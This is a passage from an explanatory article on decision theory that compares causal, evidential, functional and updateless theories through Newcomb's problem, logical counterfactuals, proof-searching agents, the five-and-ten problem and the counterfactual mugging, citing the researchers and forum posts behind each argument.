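| CDT (Carl) | A different act | q / q | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT (Fiona) | A different output of the function | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If everything that correlates with an act is an effect of that act, as in most everyday choices, all three agents get the same figures. Eve and Fiona disagree when the act is evidence of something that the function's output does not affect, such as the lesion in the smoking problem. Fiona's method, unlike Eve's, also works when she is certain what she will do, because "do" sets the output node to the value she wants to consider, whatever its probability was.

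MacDermott and colleagues point out that in Newcomb's problem, unlike the twin dilemma, the graph would look the same if every arrow stood for ordinary physical causation. Changing the agent's rule before the predictor examined her would cause a different prediction, so a causal theorist who chose among rules instead of acts would also take one box. Logical dependence still matters for Carl, because he is already standing in front of the boxes and nothing he does now can cause his rule to have been different yesterday. He can treat his present deliberation as settling what the predictor found only if he accepts that both depend on the same function.

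### The reply to the dominance argument

Fiona accepts most of the dominance argument for two-boxing: box B is either full or empty, she would like the extra $1,000 in either case, and her choice can't cause the box to be full. But she rejects the assumption that, because she can't cause the contents of box B to change, she may hold them fixed while she considers different outputs of her decision function. The contents depend on that function's output, so when she varies the output, she has to let them vary too.

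Yudkowsky and Soares compare Carl's way of supposing to being handed a working calculator and asked to imagine that it shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. The comparison hurts Carl's case less than it seems to, because calculators do malfunction and this predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so an act that doesn't match the prediction is possible. Fiona's method does require her to imagine something impossible, since a function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say that Carl's method does too in a deterministic world, where he can perform only one act. The dispute is therefore about which kind of supposition an agent should use to choose.

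A common objection to Fiona's choice comes from the same disagreement. By the end of her calculation she knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. Carl's method would then value two-boxing at $991,000 and one-boxing at $990,000, and it seems foolish of her to leave the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when she values taking both, she supposes that her function outputs "both boxes". In that hypothetical box B is probably empty, so the 99% does not apply. Her reasoning is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks she should value both acts by what she believes about the box in front of her.

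FDT has a dominance principle of its own. One act dominates another if, with all the relevant subjunctive dependencies held constant, switching the function's output to it is sometimes better and never worse. Fiona therefore sorts the four payoffs by whether the predictor is right, instead of by what is in the box:

| Output of Fiona's function | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
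| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is perfect, only the first column is possible, and one-boxing dominates. If the predictor can be wrong, neither act dominates, because two-boxing is better in the second column. Yudkowsky and Soares say that switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off, but with a 99% accurate predictor this is true only on average. Fiona therefore takes one box in the standard problem because it has the higher expected value. Her dominance principle guarantees only that she never chooses an act that is dominated in this sense.

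Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that their version of dominance is neutral. Every way of building hypotheticals has its own version, and they mention an evidential one on which refraining from smoking "dominates" in the lesion problem. So neither Carl, who follows CDT, nor Fiona, who follows FDT, can use their own version of dominance as independent evidence for their theory.

Soares and Levinstein try to discredit causal dominance with a case in which it leads to a plainly bad choice. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen where to look. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. If Death looks in the wrong place, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $500 to her after the cost of the climb. If she climbs and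 survives, she ends up $1 worse off than if she had died in a city.

| She goes to | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent rules out climbing Olympus because, wherever Death is, she would do better in either city. She goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she compares $0 in either city with $500 on Olympus, and climbs.

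The case is persuasive if you think it foolish to give up $500 for a chance of escape that you know you do not have. A committed causal theorist can still answer, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that Death's location was already fixed and that, wherever he was, she would have done better in a city. An EDT agent would also choose the climb, so the case is evidence against CDT but does not favour FDT over EDT.

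### Where the graph comes from

Fiona can't use her formula until someone has drawn a graph showing what depends on her function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version that didn't need a graph. It replaced the "do" operator with one called "true", which would have adjusted the agent's beliefs to fit any mathematical statement she wanted to suppose, but it was not clear how to define "true". Taking the graph as given let them use Pearl's "do" operator instead.

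Fiona cannot tell from the predictor's accuracy alone whether to draw an arrow from her function's output to the prediction. Neal argues that a real predictor could be accurate enough to create a Newcomb problem by sorting people into categories and recording how often the members of each take one box. Like the predictor who goes by nationality, this one need not follow anyone's reasoning. If Fiona therefore leaves the arrow out, her formula gives "both boxes", which Neal thinks is correct in this case.

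Neal also argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. He concludes that CDT then recommends taking only the opaque box, because she may be the simulation whose choice leads the predictor to fill it. If he is right, Fiona and Carl could agree about both of his predictors. They would still disagree about a predictor, such as Soares's Omicron, who follows the agent's reasoning without creating a conscious copy of her.

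Even when the predictor's method is known, it is unclear how an agent could discover the right graph. MacDermott and colleagues compare what followers of each theory would need to find out. An EDT agent can watch similar people face the problem and record what they choose and receive. A CDT agent needs something like a randomized trial, with acts assigned at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if her function had a different output everywhere it is computed, and nobody knows of an experiment that could show this, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

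For Newcomb's problem, a researcher could come close by randomly assigning decision rules to people before the predictor examined them, then checking which boxes the predictor filled. MacDermott and colleagues describe this procedure for the version of CDT in which agents choose among rules. The experiment would show that having a one-boxing rule in advance causes the predictor to fill the box, which Carl already accepts, but not that he should let the box's contents vary when he imagines choosing differently now.

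Defenders of FDT reply that causal theorists also rely on graphs they are given. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that Carl's method needs a graph in which his act is a single node. An accurate description of the world would have no such node, only neurons or transistors whose activity adds up to an act. According to Arbital, many discussions of CDT also simply treat the causal counterfactuals as obvious. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete rigour from FDT alone, but CDT still has a stronger basis for its graphs, because Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence.

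Arbital concedes that there is no general algorithm for building graphs that include logical facts. It is unclear whether the TDT version can handle anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. Soares and Levinstein say that FDT also needs an account of how similar two algorithms must be, the difficulty raised by crude predictors. They leave these gaps open because they think it is clear, in the problems they discuss, what depends on the agent's function. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows that the predictor modelled her can draw the graph's arrows by common sense, but in a less clear-cut problem she would have to work out what else would be different if a mathematical fact were different.

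## How to reason about a function having a different output

To compare her options in Newcomb's problem, Fiona supposes first that her decision function outputs "one box", and then that it outputs "both boxes". Because the function is deterministic, one of these suppositions must be false in the way that "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is false. It would still be false if history had gone differently. Decision theorists call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and philosophers call it a counterpossible.

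In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Suppose Fiona's function outputs "one box", and someone could prove this from her code and the rules of arithmetic. If she then supposes that it outputs "both boxes", she has a contradiction. From this she can derive that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars or, in Schwarz's example, that it holds a round square, so deduction alone can't tell her what two-boxing is worth.

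People still reason about false mathematics. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That statement seems sensible, and it would still seem so if somebody proved P = NP false. But by the principle of explosion, it would then be no better supported than the statement that if P = NP were true, encryption would be perfectly safe.

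### Whether impossible suppositions can guide anyone

Philosophers disagree about whether a statement of this kind can ever be false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the dispute with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that people would have been surprised if he had succeeded, and false that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. But on the standard theory of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both statements are true, because there is no possible world in which Hobbes succeeded without these effects. Vacuists accept this result. Non-vacuists hold that some such statements are false, and many add impossible worlds to the theory to determine which ones.

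Fiona has to agree with the non-vacuists. Vacuists hold both that box B would be empty if her function output "both boxes" and that it would be full, so on their view her hypotheticals would be useless.

Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a good account of such reasoning, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably ask what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of a general theory, enough to work out how a prediction would change if her own function had a different output.

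The comparison with mathematicians works only while the agent doesn't know the answer. Nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, so supposing it false is not yet absurd. Arbital makes a similar distinction using the number 91, which looks prime until you notice that it is 7 × 13. It is less obviously impossible for 91 to be prime than for it to be sometimes prime and sometimes not. While Fiona is still deliberating, her supposition is impossible in the less obvious way. She would be in a worse position if she could already prove what she was going to do.

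Schwarz also worries that Fiona's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes a different output. She has to stay certain of elementary arithmetic, or she couldn't add up her winnings, but arithmetic and her code together entail the output she actually has. She would be certain of the premises while denying the conclusion, which no ordinary probability function permits. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on preference and belief, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something. Fiona is less peculiar than this suggests, since every real reasoner can know a program's code without knowing its output, and so falls short of this standard before supposing anything. But that doesn't make the theorem apply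 to her.

### Supposing a different function

The agent might try to avoid all this by supposing that she used a different function, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. A follower of FDT′ has a list of decision functions. She works out how well she would do with each, then takes the action that the best one outputs. Her actual function, d, is the procedure of going through this list, and d is not on the list.

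In Newcomb's problem, the predictor modelled d. Let f be a function on the list that takes one box. If the agent imagines only that she uses f, the prediction doesn't change, because it was about d, and taking one box looks $1,000 worse than taking both, as it does to a CDT agent. To make the prediction depend on her choice, she has to imagine that the predictor foresaw f's choice. But the predictor examined d, so she has to imagine d behaving as f does, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

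### Logical facts as nodes in a graph

FDT's formula takes a graph of logical facts as given. Soares and Fallenstein ask what an agent would need to know to construct one. Their example is a twin dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

To draw the arrow from her algorithm to the other player's act, the agent has to recognize that he is running it too, even if he wrote it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. Finding exact copies would not be enough either. Suppose the other player does the same as she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. His act then depends partly on her algorithm and partly on chance:

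- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

She should cooperate, but an agent who looked only for exact copies would wrongly treat his act as independent of hers and defect.

She also needs to know how far a change should spread through the graph. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Presumably 1048 + 6288 would be 3159 too, and perhaps 6288 + 1049 would be 3160. But if all the rules of arithmetic still held, 3159 would equal 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides would give 0 = 4177, and then every sum would have every answer. So the change has to stop somewhere, but there is no general rule for where.

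The same question arises for decision functions. The player who matches the agent 80% of the time obviously has to change when she does. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen to algorithms that merely correlate with hers, or to people whose choices rest on a rough model of her. Schwarz asks whether Fiona, when she supposes that the function outputs "both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, may hold fixed its output in the twin dilemma. If she may not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. A person who draws the graph by hand can settle each case as she thinks best, but she then supplies the counterfactuals herself.

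### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a method that needs no graph, which they call proof-based UDT. The agent and its surroundings are both programs. The agent looks for a proof that a certain act leads to a certain payoff, starting with the best payoff, and performs the first act for which it finds one. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which a logician can also express facts about programs. For Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code, the two programs might look like this:

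```
def world():
    if agent() == "one box":        # the predictor runs the agent
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    if agent() == "one box":        # the agent chooses
        return box_B
    else:
        return box_B + 1000

def agent():
    for payoff in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for act in ["both boxes", "one box"]:
            if some proof shows that
               (agent() == act) implies (world() == payoff):
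                return act
    return "both boxes"
```

The agent first looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000. It finds none, because it would have to return "one box" when the predictor ran it and "both boxes" when it chose, and the same function can't do both. It then looks for a proof of $1,000,000. There is no such proof for "both boxes", which yields $1,000. There is a short proof for "one box". If "one box" replaces agent() on both lines where world() calls it, the program fills box B and returns its contents, so the agent takes one box.

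This proof depends only on the fact that world() calls the same function twice, not on how the agent works. If the predictor used a differently written copy, the search would still succeed as long as somebody could prove that the two programs always agree. The program also has no built-in preference for one box. If a programmer replaced the predictor's lines with one that always filled box B, the agent would find a proof that "both boxes" leads to $1,001,000, and would take both.

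The principle of explosion could have made this reasoning unreliable. If there were a proof that agent() never returns "both boxes", then supposing that it did would imply anything, including a payoff of $1,001,000. But the agent would find that implication at the first step and return "both boxes", contradicting the proof. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. A similar argument rules out a proof that agent() never returns "one box". Soares and Fallenstein credit the general result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

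This protects the agent only when it is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same search to advise a program that always outputs "Low". The outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" would lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The search can easily prove that the program never outputs "Med", so it is vacuously true that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. If the search tries "Med" before "High", it picks "Med" as the best output. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they ask how complicated something has to be before it makes sense to consider what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

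The method also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists when an ordinary search might go on forever. Soares and Fallenstein excuse this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. Chance is a more serious problem for them. The standard predictor is right 99% of the time, so taking one box does not guarantee $1,000,000, and the agent can't prove that it does. If the odds are already part of the program, a programmer could have world() return the average payoff, which is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Otherwise, the agent would need the probability of each payoff given that its function has a certain output. If the function provably doesn't have that output, the condition has a probability of zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined.

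### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. There is no predictor and nothing is hidden. Even so, an agent that acts on proofs can end up taking the $5.

cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger and describes an agent that falls into it. Another program hands this agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent performs that act, and otherwise it works out the problem for itself. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between the two bills, and the other program looks only for a proof of one particular sentence, S:

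*If agent() is 5, then world() is 5, and if agent() is 10, then world() is 0.*

```
def world():
    return agent()              # the agent gets the bill it takes

def agent():
    proof = searcher()          # looks only for a proof of S
    if proof is a valid proof of S:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

S looks false, because anyone who takes the $10 bill gets $10. But it has a valid proof:

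1. Suppose that S has a proof. The searcher finds it, and the agent returns 5.
2. Then world() is 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because agent() is not 10, and in logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can establish this itself, since steps 1 and 2 concern only what two short programs do.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S" can also prove S.
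5. So S does have a proof. The searcher finds it, and the agent takes $5.

The argument depends mostly on Löb's theorem. The theorem's proof uses a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S". Suppose that L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and from these two results it can prove S. By step 3, S is true. This establishes that if L has a proof, then S, which is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L has a proof, and S follows. The system must be able to prove a few basic facts about its own proofs. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter on mathematical logic, lists these requirements as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions, and Peano arithmetic meets them.

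S is true and its proof is valid, so the agent doesn't end up with a false belief. But "if agent() is 10, then world() is 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent goes wrong by treating the statement as a description of what would happen if it did.

A contributor to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, objects that an agent like this isn't really trying to maximize anything, because somebody has programmed it to look for one arbitrary sentence and ignore every other proof. The objection has some force, since the correct comparison of the two bills has a very short proof, and an agent that went through proofs in order of length might well find it first. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Vladimir Nesov says that the searcher is dangerous because it rejects natural arguments and accepts only a spurious one, which the agent then takes seriously.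 The example therefore shows that checking whether a proof is valid is not enough to protect an agent from being misled about its own options, though it doesn't show that every agent that uses proofs would take the $5.

### Repairs and their limits

The Newcomb program above would avoid this mistake because it tries the best payoff first. It would quickly prove that taking the $10 bill leads to $10. But it still needs an oracle and gives bad advice to other programs.

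Another repair is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform some act, and if it finds one, it immediately performs that act. With this rule, a consistent system can't prove S. S states that taking $10 leads to $0, but the world program pays $10 for that act, so anyone who had proved S could go on to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would find this proof and take the $10, contradicting the proof. If the search for such proofs stops too early, however, the agent may miss the proof that it won't take the $10 and may still act on a proof of S.

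In *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, another online discussion, participants consider hiding the agent's code from the proof system. Without the code, the system can't prove what the agent does with a proof of S, so step 3 fails. One participant points out that this restores a barrier between the agent and the world, which is a serious drawback in Newcomb's problem. The system could still prove that world() calls agent() twice, but if the predictor used a copy of the code under another name, the system couldn't prove that the copy matches the agent.

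Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a simulated market in which traders bet on whether the statements are true. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that can keep an agent from taking a good action. In the five-and-ten problem, such a trader would bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. If the bet moves the market enough, the agent takes the $5. The bet is then cancelled, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

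The usual remedy is to have the agent try every act with some small probability, so that it gathers evidence about acts it would normally avoid. This works for the two bills, because a few experiments with the $10 bankrupt the trader. It works badly for Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's usual choice but not its random experiments. The contents of box B then don't vary with the experiments, and the agent learns that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a related example against EDT, in which an agent would take the best act only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. When it considers that act, it concludes that it must be damaged and would pay to be reset. An agent that judges an unusual choice by what usually accompanies it may misjudge what would happen if it made that choice for good reasons.

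### Supposing a different kind of agent

Fiona could avoid supposing something impossible by adopting Schwarz's more modest supposition, that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents are possible whether or not they follow FDT, so her probabilities can remain coherent. This seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined what kind of agent she was.

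To adopt the suggestion, Fiona would have to stop being certain that she follows FDT. Followers of FDT take one box, so when she supposes that she is the kind of agent who takes both, she has to allow that she follows some other rule. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they hold fixed her knowledge that she follows FDT. Giving up that certainty may not matter much, since human beings don't fully know their own algorithms. Arbital lists formulating a logical decision theory for such agents as an open problem.

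Losing the connection to other people who use the same function would be a bigger problem for her. If Fiona imagines only that she herself is a different kind of agent, she has no reason to imagine that a twin in another room, or a stranger across the universe, is different too. That helps the man in Schwarz's case about having children, because he no longer has to take his father's choice into account. But it also removes FDT's reason for cooperating with the twin. Fiona could instead suppose that everyone like her is different, but then she would need to say who counts as like her, just as she had to decide which nodes of the graph should change.

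She would also have to decide how to make the supposition. If she treats it as news, she refrains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, as a follower of EDT would. If she traces the effects of having had a different character before the predictor examined her, she takes one box and smokes, but then she reasons much like a causal theorist who chooses among rules instead of acts. Schwarz says FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's proposal in "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". He would take both boxes himself, and he raises the alternative only because he can't see why FDT needs an impossible supposition.

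### Work from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers make some of these ideas more precise but don't say what else would change if a function had a different output. Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds into those that obey classical logic and those that don't. In a world that obeys classical logic, gold might have atomic number 50. Many philosophers think this is impossible, since having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, but people can reason about it in the ordinary way and conclude that gold would still be a metal. In worlds that don't obey classical logic, the truth of each sentence is stipulated separately, so a contradiction can be true without making everything else true.

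This stops the explosion but doesn't help Fiona choose. If her code and the rules of arithmetic stay the same while her function has a different output, the world she is imagining contradicts itself, so it is one of the worlds that break the laws of logic. Box B is full in some of these worlds and empty in others. Huang and Wen's system uses a selection function to pick the worlds that matter for a given supposition. When the supposition is contradictory, the function must pick worlds where it is true, but there are few other constraints. Somebody would still have to explain why Fiona should consider the worlds in which the prediction matches her output.

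When game theorists ask whether a player could do better by changing her policy, they normally hold the other players' policies fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption for agents whose policies may be functionally related, and includes the possible relations in its model. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would do better by changing her policy once the effect on the other's policy is counted. But the definition of this equilibrium assumes a commonly agreed method for evaluating what would happen if an agent behaved differently, and the right method for logical counterfactuals is disputed.

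## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the beliefs she held before making her observations to work out which policy is best, then performs the act that this policy assigns to what she has observed. In the standard Newcomb's problem, she sees nothing that bears on the prediction, so she gets the same answer whether she uses these earlier beliefs or her current ones. In other problems she first learns something relevant, such as how a coin landed, and the two sets of beliefs can then lead to different acts.

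### Dai's first version

Wei Dai described the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, before it had its present name. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returned Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X would receive Y. A program that calls a differently written but equivalent subroutine would be affected in the same way. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

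S doesn't know which program its universe is, so its programmer gives it a list of candidates, a weight for each, and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each output it could return on X, S estimates how the programs would run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which Dai assumes is available but doesn't say how to build. This subroutine serves the same purpose as logical counterfactuals in FDT, so UDT needs a solution to the same problem.

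S never updates its original weights on possible worlds, even after it observes X. An ordinary agent who observes X gives zero probability to every world in which she would not have observed it, and scales up the rest. If S can tell that a program never calls it with input X and doesn't depend on its output in any other way, it can ignore that program when it compares its options, because the program runs identically whatever S returns.

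Choosing a policy usually has the same effect as updating. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the actual colour. If the first ball was red, the agent does best to answer 4/9 for the second, as a Bayesian would. The two methods give different answers only when what the agent would do after an observation affects worlds where it doesn't make that observation. A predictor can create this dependence by acting on its prediction of how the agent would respond to something that never happens.

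### Choosing the whole mapping at once

In Dai's first version, S chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that doing this for every input would produce the best mapping from inputs to outputs. In February 2010, he gave a counterexample and a fix in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

In the counterexample, two copies of an agent have the same goals, but one sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. They cannot communicate, and each wins $10 if one says "A" and the other says "B", and nothing otherwise. To work out the value of saying "A", the first copy needs to know what S returns on the input 2, and supposing that S returns "A" on the input 1 doesn't settle this. If she reasons that her copy thinks as she does and will therefore give the same answer, both of her options look worthless.

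Under the repaired version, UDT 1.1, each copy compares whole mappings:

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Each copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best. Since the copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way, perhaps by taking the first in alphabetical order. The first copy then says "A" and the second says "B".

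McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as a formula. The expected utility of a mapping f is

EU(f) = the sum, over every E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

E is a possible way for the world programs to run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent implements f, a mapping from inputs to acts. The agent finds the mapping f\* with the highest expected utility. When she receives input X, she returns f\*(X). Finding f\* doesn't require X, so she could do it once and then look up each act. In practice, this search would take far too long for most agents. With two possible acts and a hundred possible observations, there are more than 10³⁰ mappings to compare.

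FDT's published formula likewise picks a single act. MacDermott and colleagues warn against confusing this with updating, since an agent can choose a single act without first revising her beliefs. In the policy form that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, FDT is very close to UDT 1.1. The remaining difference is how the agent supposes that she has a certain policy. An FDT agent sets a node in a graph, whereas Dai intended an evidential method, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned her algorithm's output. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless group UDT with FDT, because neither has a complete formal definition and their inventors appear to have had the same dependence in mind.

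### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, the best-known test of updateless reasoning, is slightly older than UDT. Vladimir Nesov posted it on LessWrong in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In the problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and, in Nesov's version, always predicts correctly. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

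| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays. Dai includes the problem in his 2009 post as a short program, with heads and tails swapped. In Nesov's labelling, the program requests money from S if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, the program calls a predictor to predict what S would have returned on tails. S can't ignore the heads run when it sees tails, because the payoff in that run depends on its answer. So even Dai's first version pays, without comparing whole mappings.

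Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability r, a policy of paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), since the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is worth more whenever r is above 50.5%.

The obvious objection to paying is that the agent already knows the coin landed tails, so she will lose $100 and never see the $10,000. Nesov stipulates that she will never meet Omega again, so she can't justify paying as an investment in future games. He also stipulates that, even if physics produces many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so she can't justify it as a favour to a version of herself who saw heads. Paying is harder to defend than one-boxing in this respect, because one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars, while anyone who pays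 Omega after seeing tails is certain to leave poorer.

Defenders of paying reply that the agent would have committed to it before the coin toss. Nesov imagines a contract under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused to pay Omega. Followers of CDT and EDT would sign it, but they refuse to pay if they haven't signed anything. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and points out that it would give an AI an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A causal theorist can answer, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that an earlier commitment would have been worth making but it is now too late.

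One commenter on Nesov's post asks you to imagine Omega saying that the coin landed heads and that you would have received $10,000 if you had been willing to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person you have to pay when tails comes up. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed and she is on the losing side. They agree about the payoffs, but the first wants the best policy for someone who might have seen either side, while the second wants the best act for someone who knows that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent thinks that seeing tails has no bearing on which policy is best, so she pays even though she doesn't expect to profit from it.

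The same comments give a more everyday example. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys you one with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you to repay him. Most people would feel they owed him the money, but the case supports paying Omega less than it seems to, because Bob is a friend, you may want similar favours later, and nothing suggests he would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him.

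In a symmetrical variant without the certain loss, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one who always refuses gains nothing. This is a good argument for taking an unrealized result into account, but an agent could accept it and still refuse Nesov's Omega. She might be sure that she will answer the same way on heads and tails because the two requests are alike. Paying is then evidence that she would have paid on the other result, and she collects the $10,000 in the actual world. In Nesov's version, she gets no such reward for paying once she has seen tails.

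*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a different justification for paying, which is that the agent is cooperating with her past self. This leads to the same acts and may sound less absurd. But it makes paying look more like keeping a promise than maximizing expected utility, and someone who feels no loyalty to her past self would need another reason to pay.

### Which earlier beliefs to use

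An updateless agent needs a set of beliefs to start from, and the rule against updating does not specify which. If she starts from the beliefs she held before the toss, paying is worth $4,950. If her starting beliefs already include the fact that the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100.

Commenters on Nesov's post show how much this matters by inventing a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega, and 1 − p the probability that she meets Omega. With Nesov's amounts, the policies are worth:

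- Pay Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950.
- Refuse Omega: p × $10,000.

She should pay if p is below about 33%. An ordinary agent could forget No-mega as soon as Omega appeared, but an updateless agent must still count the cases where she would have met No-mega. One commenter finds this obviously wrong and asks why anyone would use an old prior when she has a better-informed one. Others reply that the story gives us reason to believe in Omega but not in No-mega. This is a reasonable way to fill in the prior, but it makes whether she should pay depend on how likely she once thought each being was, even when she is looking at one of them.

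Dai makes the starting weights part of the algorithm's design. In the simple case, the programmer's preferences consist of a probability distribution over programs and a utility for each way a program might run. He also suggests that by default S should care about every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out that all of them physically exist. This default leaves no structure out, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and Dai says that how to translate vague human preferences into preferences over mathematics is an open problem.

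A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes using the creator's point of view. On receiving input X, the AI would work out what its creator would have entered for X in a table of the best output for every input. For Nesov's problem the entry is "pay", because the creator wrote the program before the coin toss. This gives an AI a natural starting point. It helps humans less, because they have no creator's table and their earliest beliefs were those of an infant.

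### Six theories from two distinctions

MacDermott and colleagues separate updatelessness from the question of how an agent should suppose an act. Let D be her act, R her decision rule, O what she has observed and U her utility. An updateful agent compares acts and takes O into account. An updateless agent compares rules and leaves O out. Crossing this distinction with the evidential, causal and functional methods gives six theories:

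- Evidential: E(U | D, O) if updateful, and E(U | R) if updateless.
- Causal: E(U | do(D), O) if updateful, and E(U | do(R)) if updateless, in a graph of physical causes.
- Functional: the same two formulas as for the causal method, in a graph that also includes logical dependence.

Ordinary EDT and CDT are both updateful, and MacDermott and colleagues use "FDT" for the updateless functional theory. They give these verdicts, including some for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes:

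| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes visible | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
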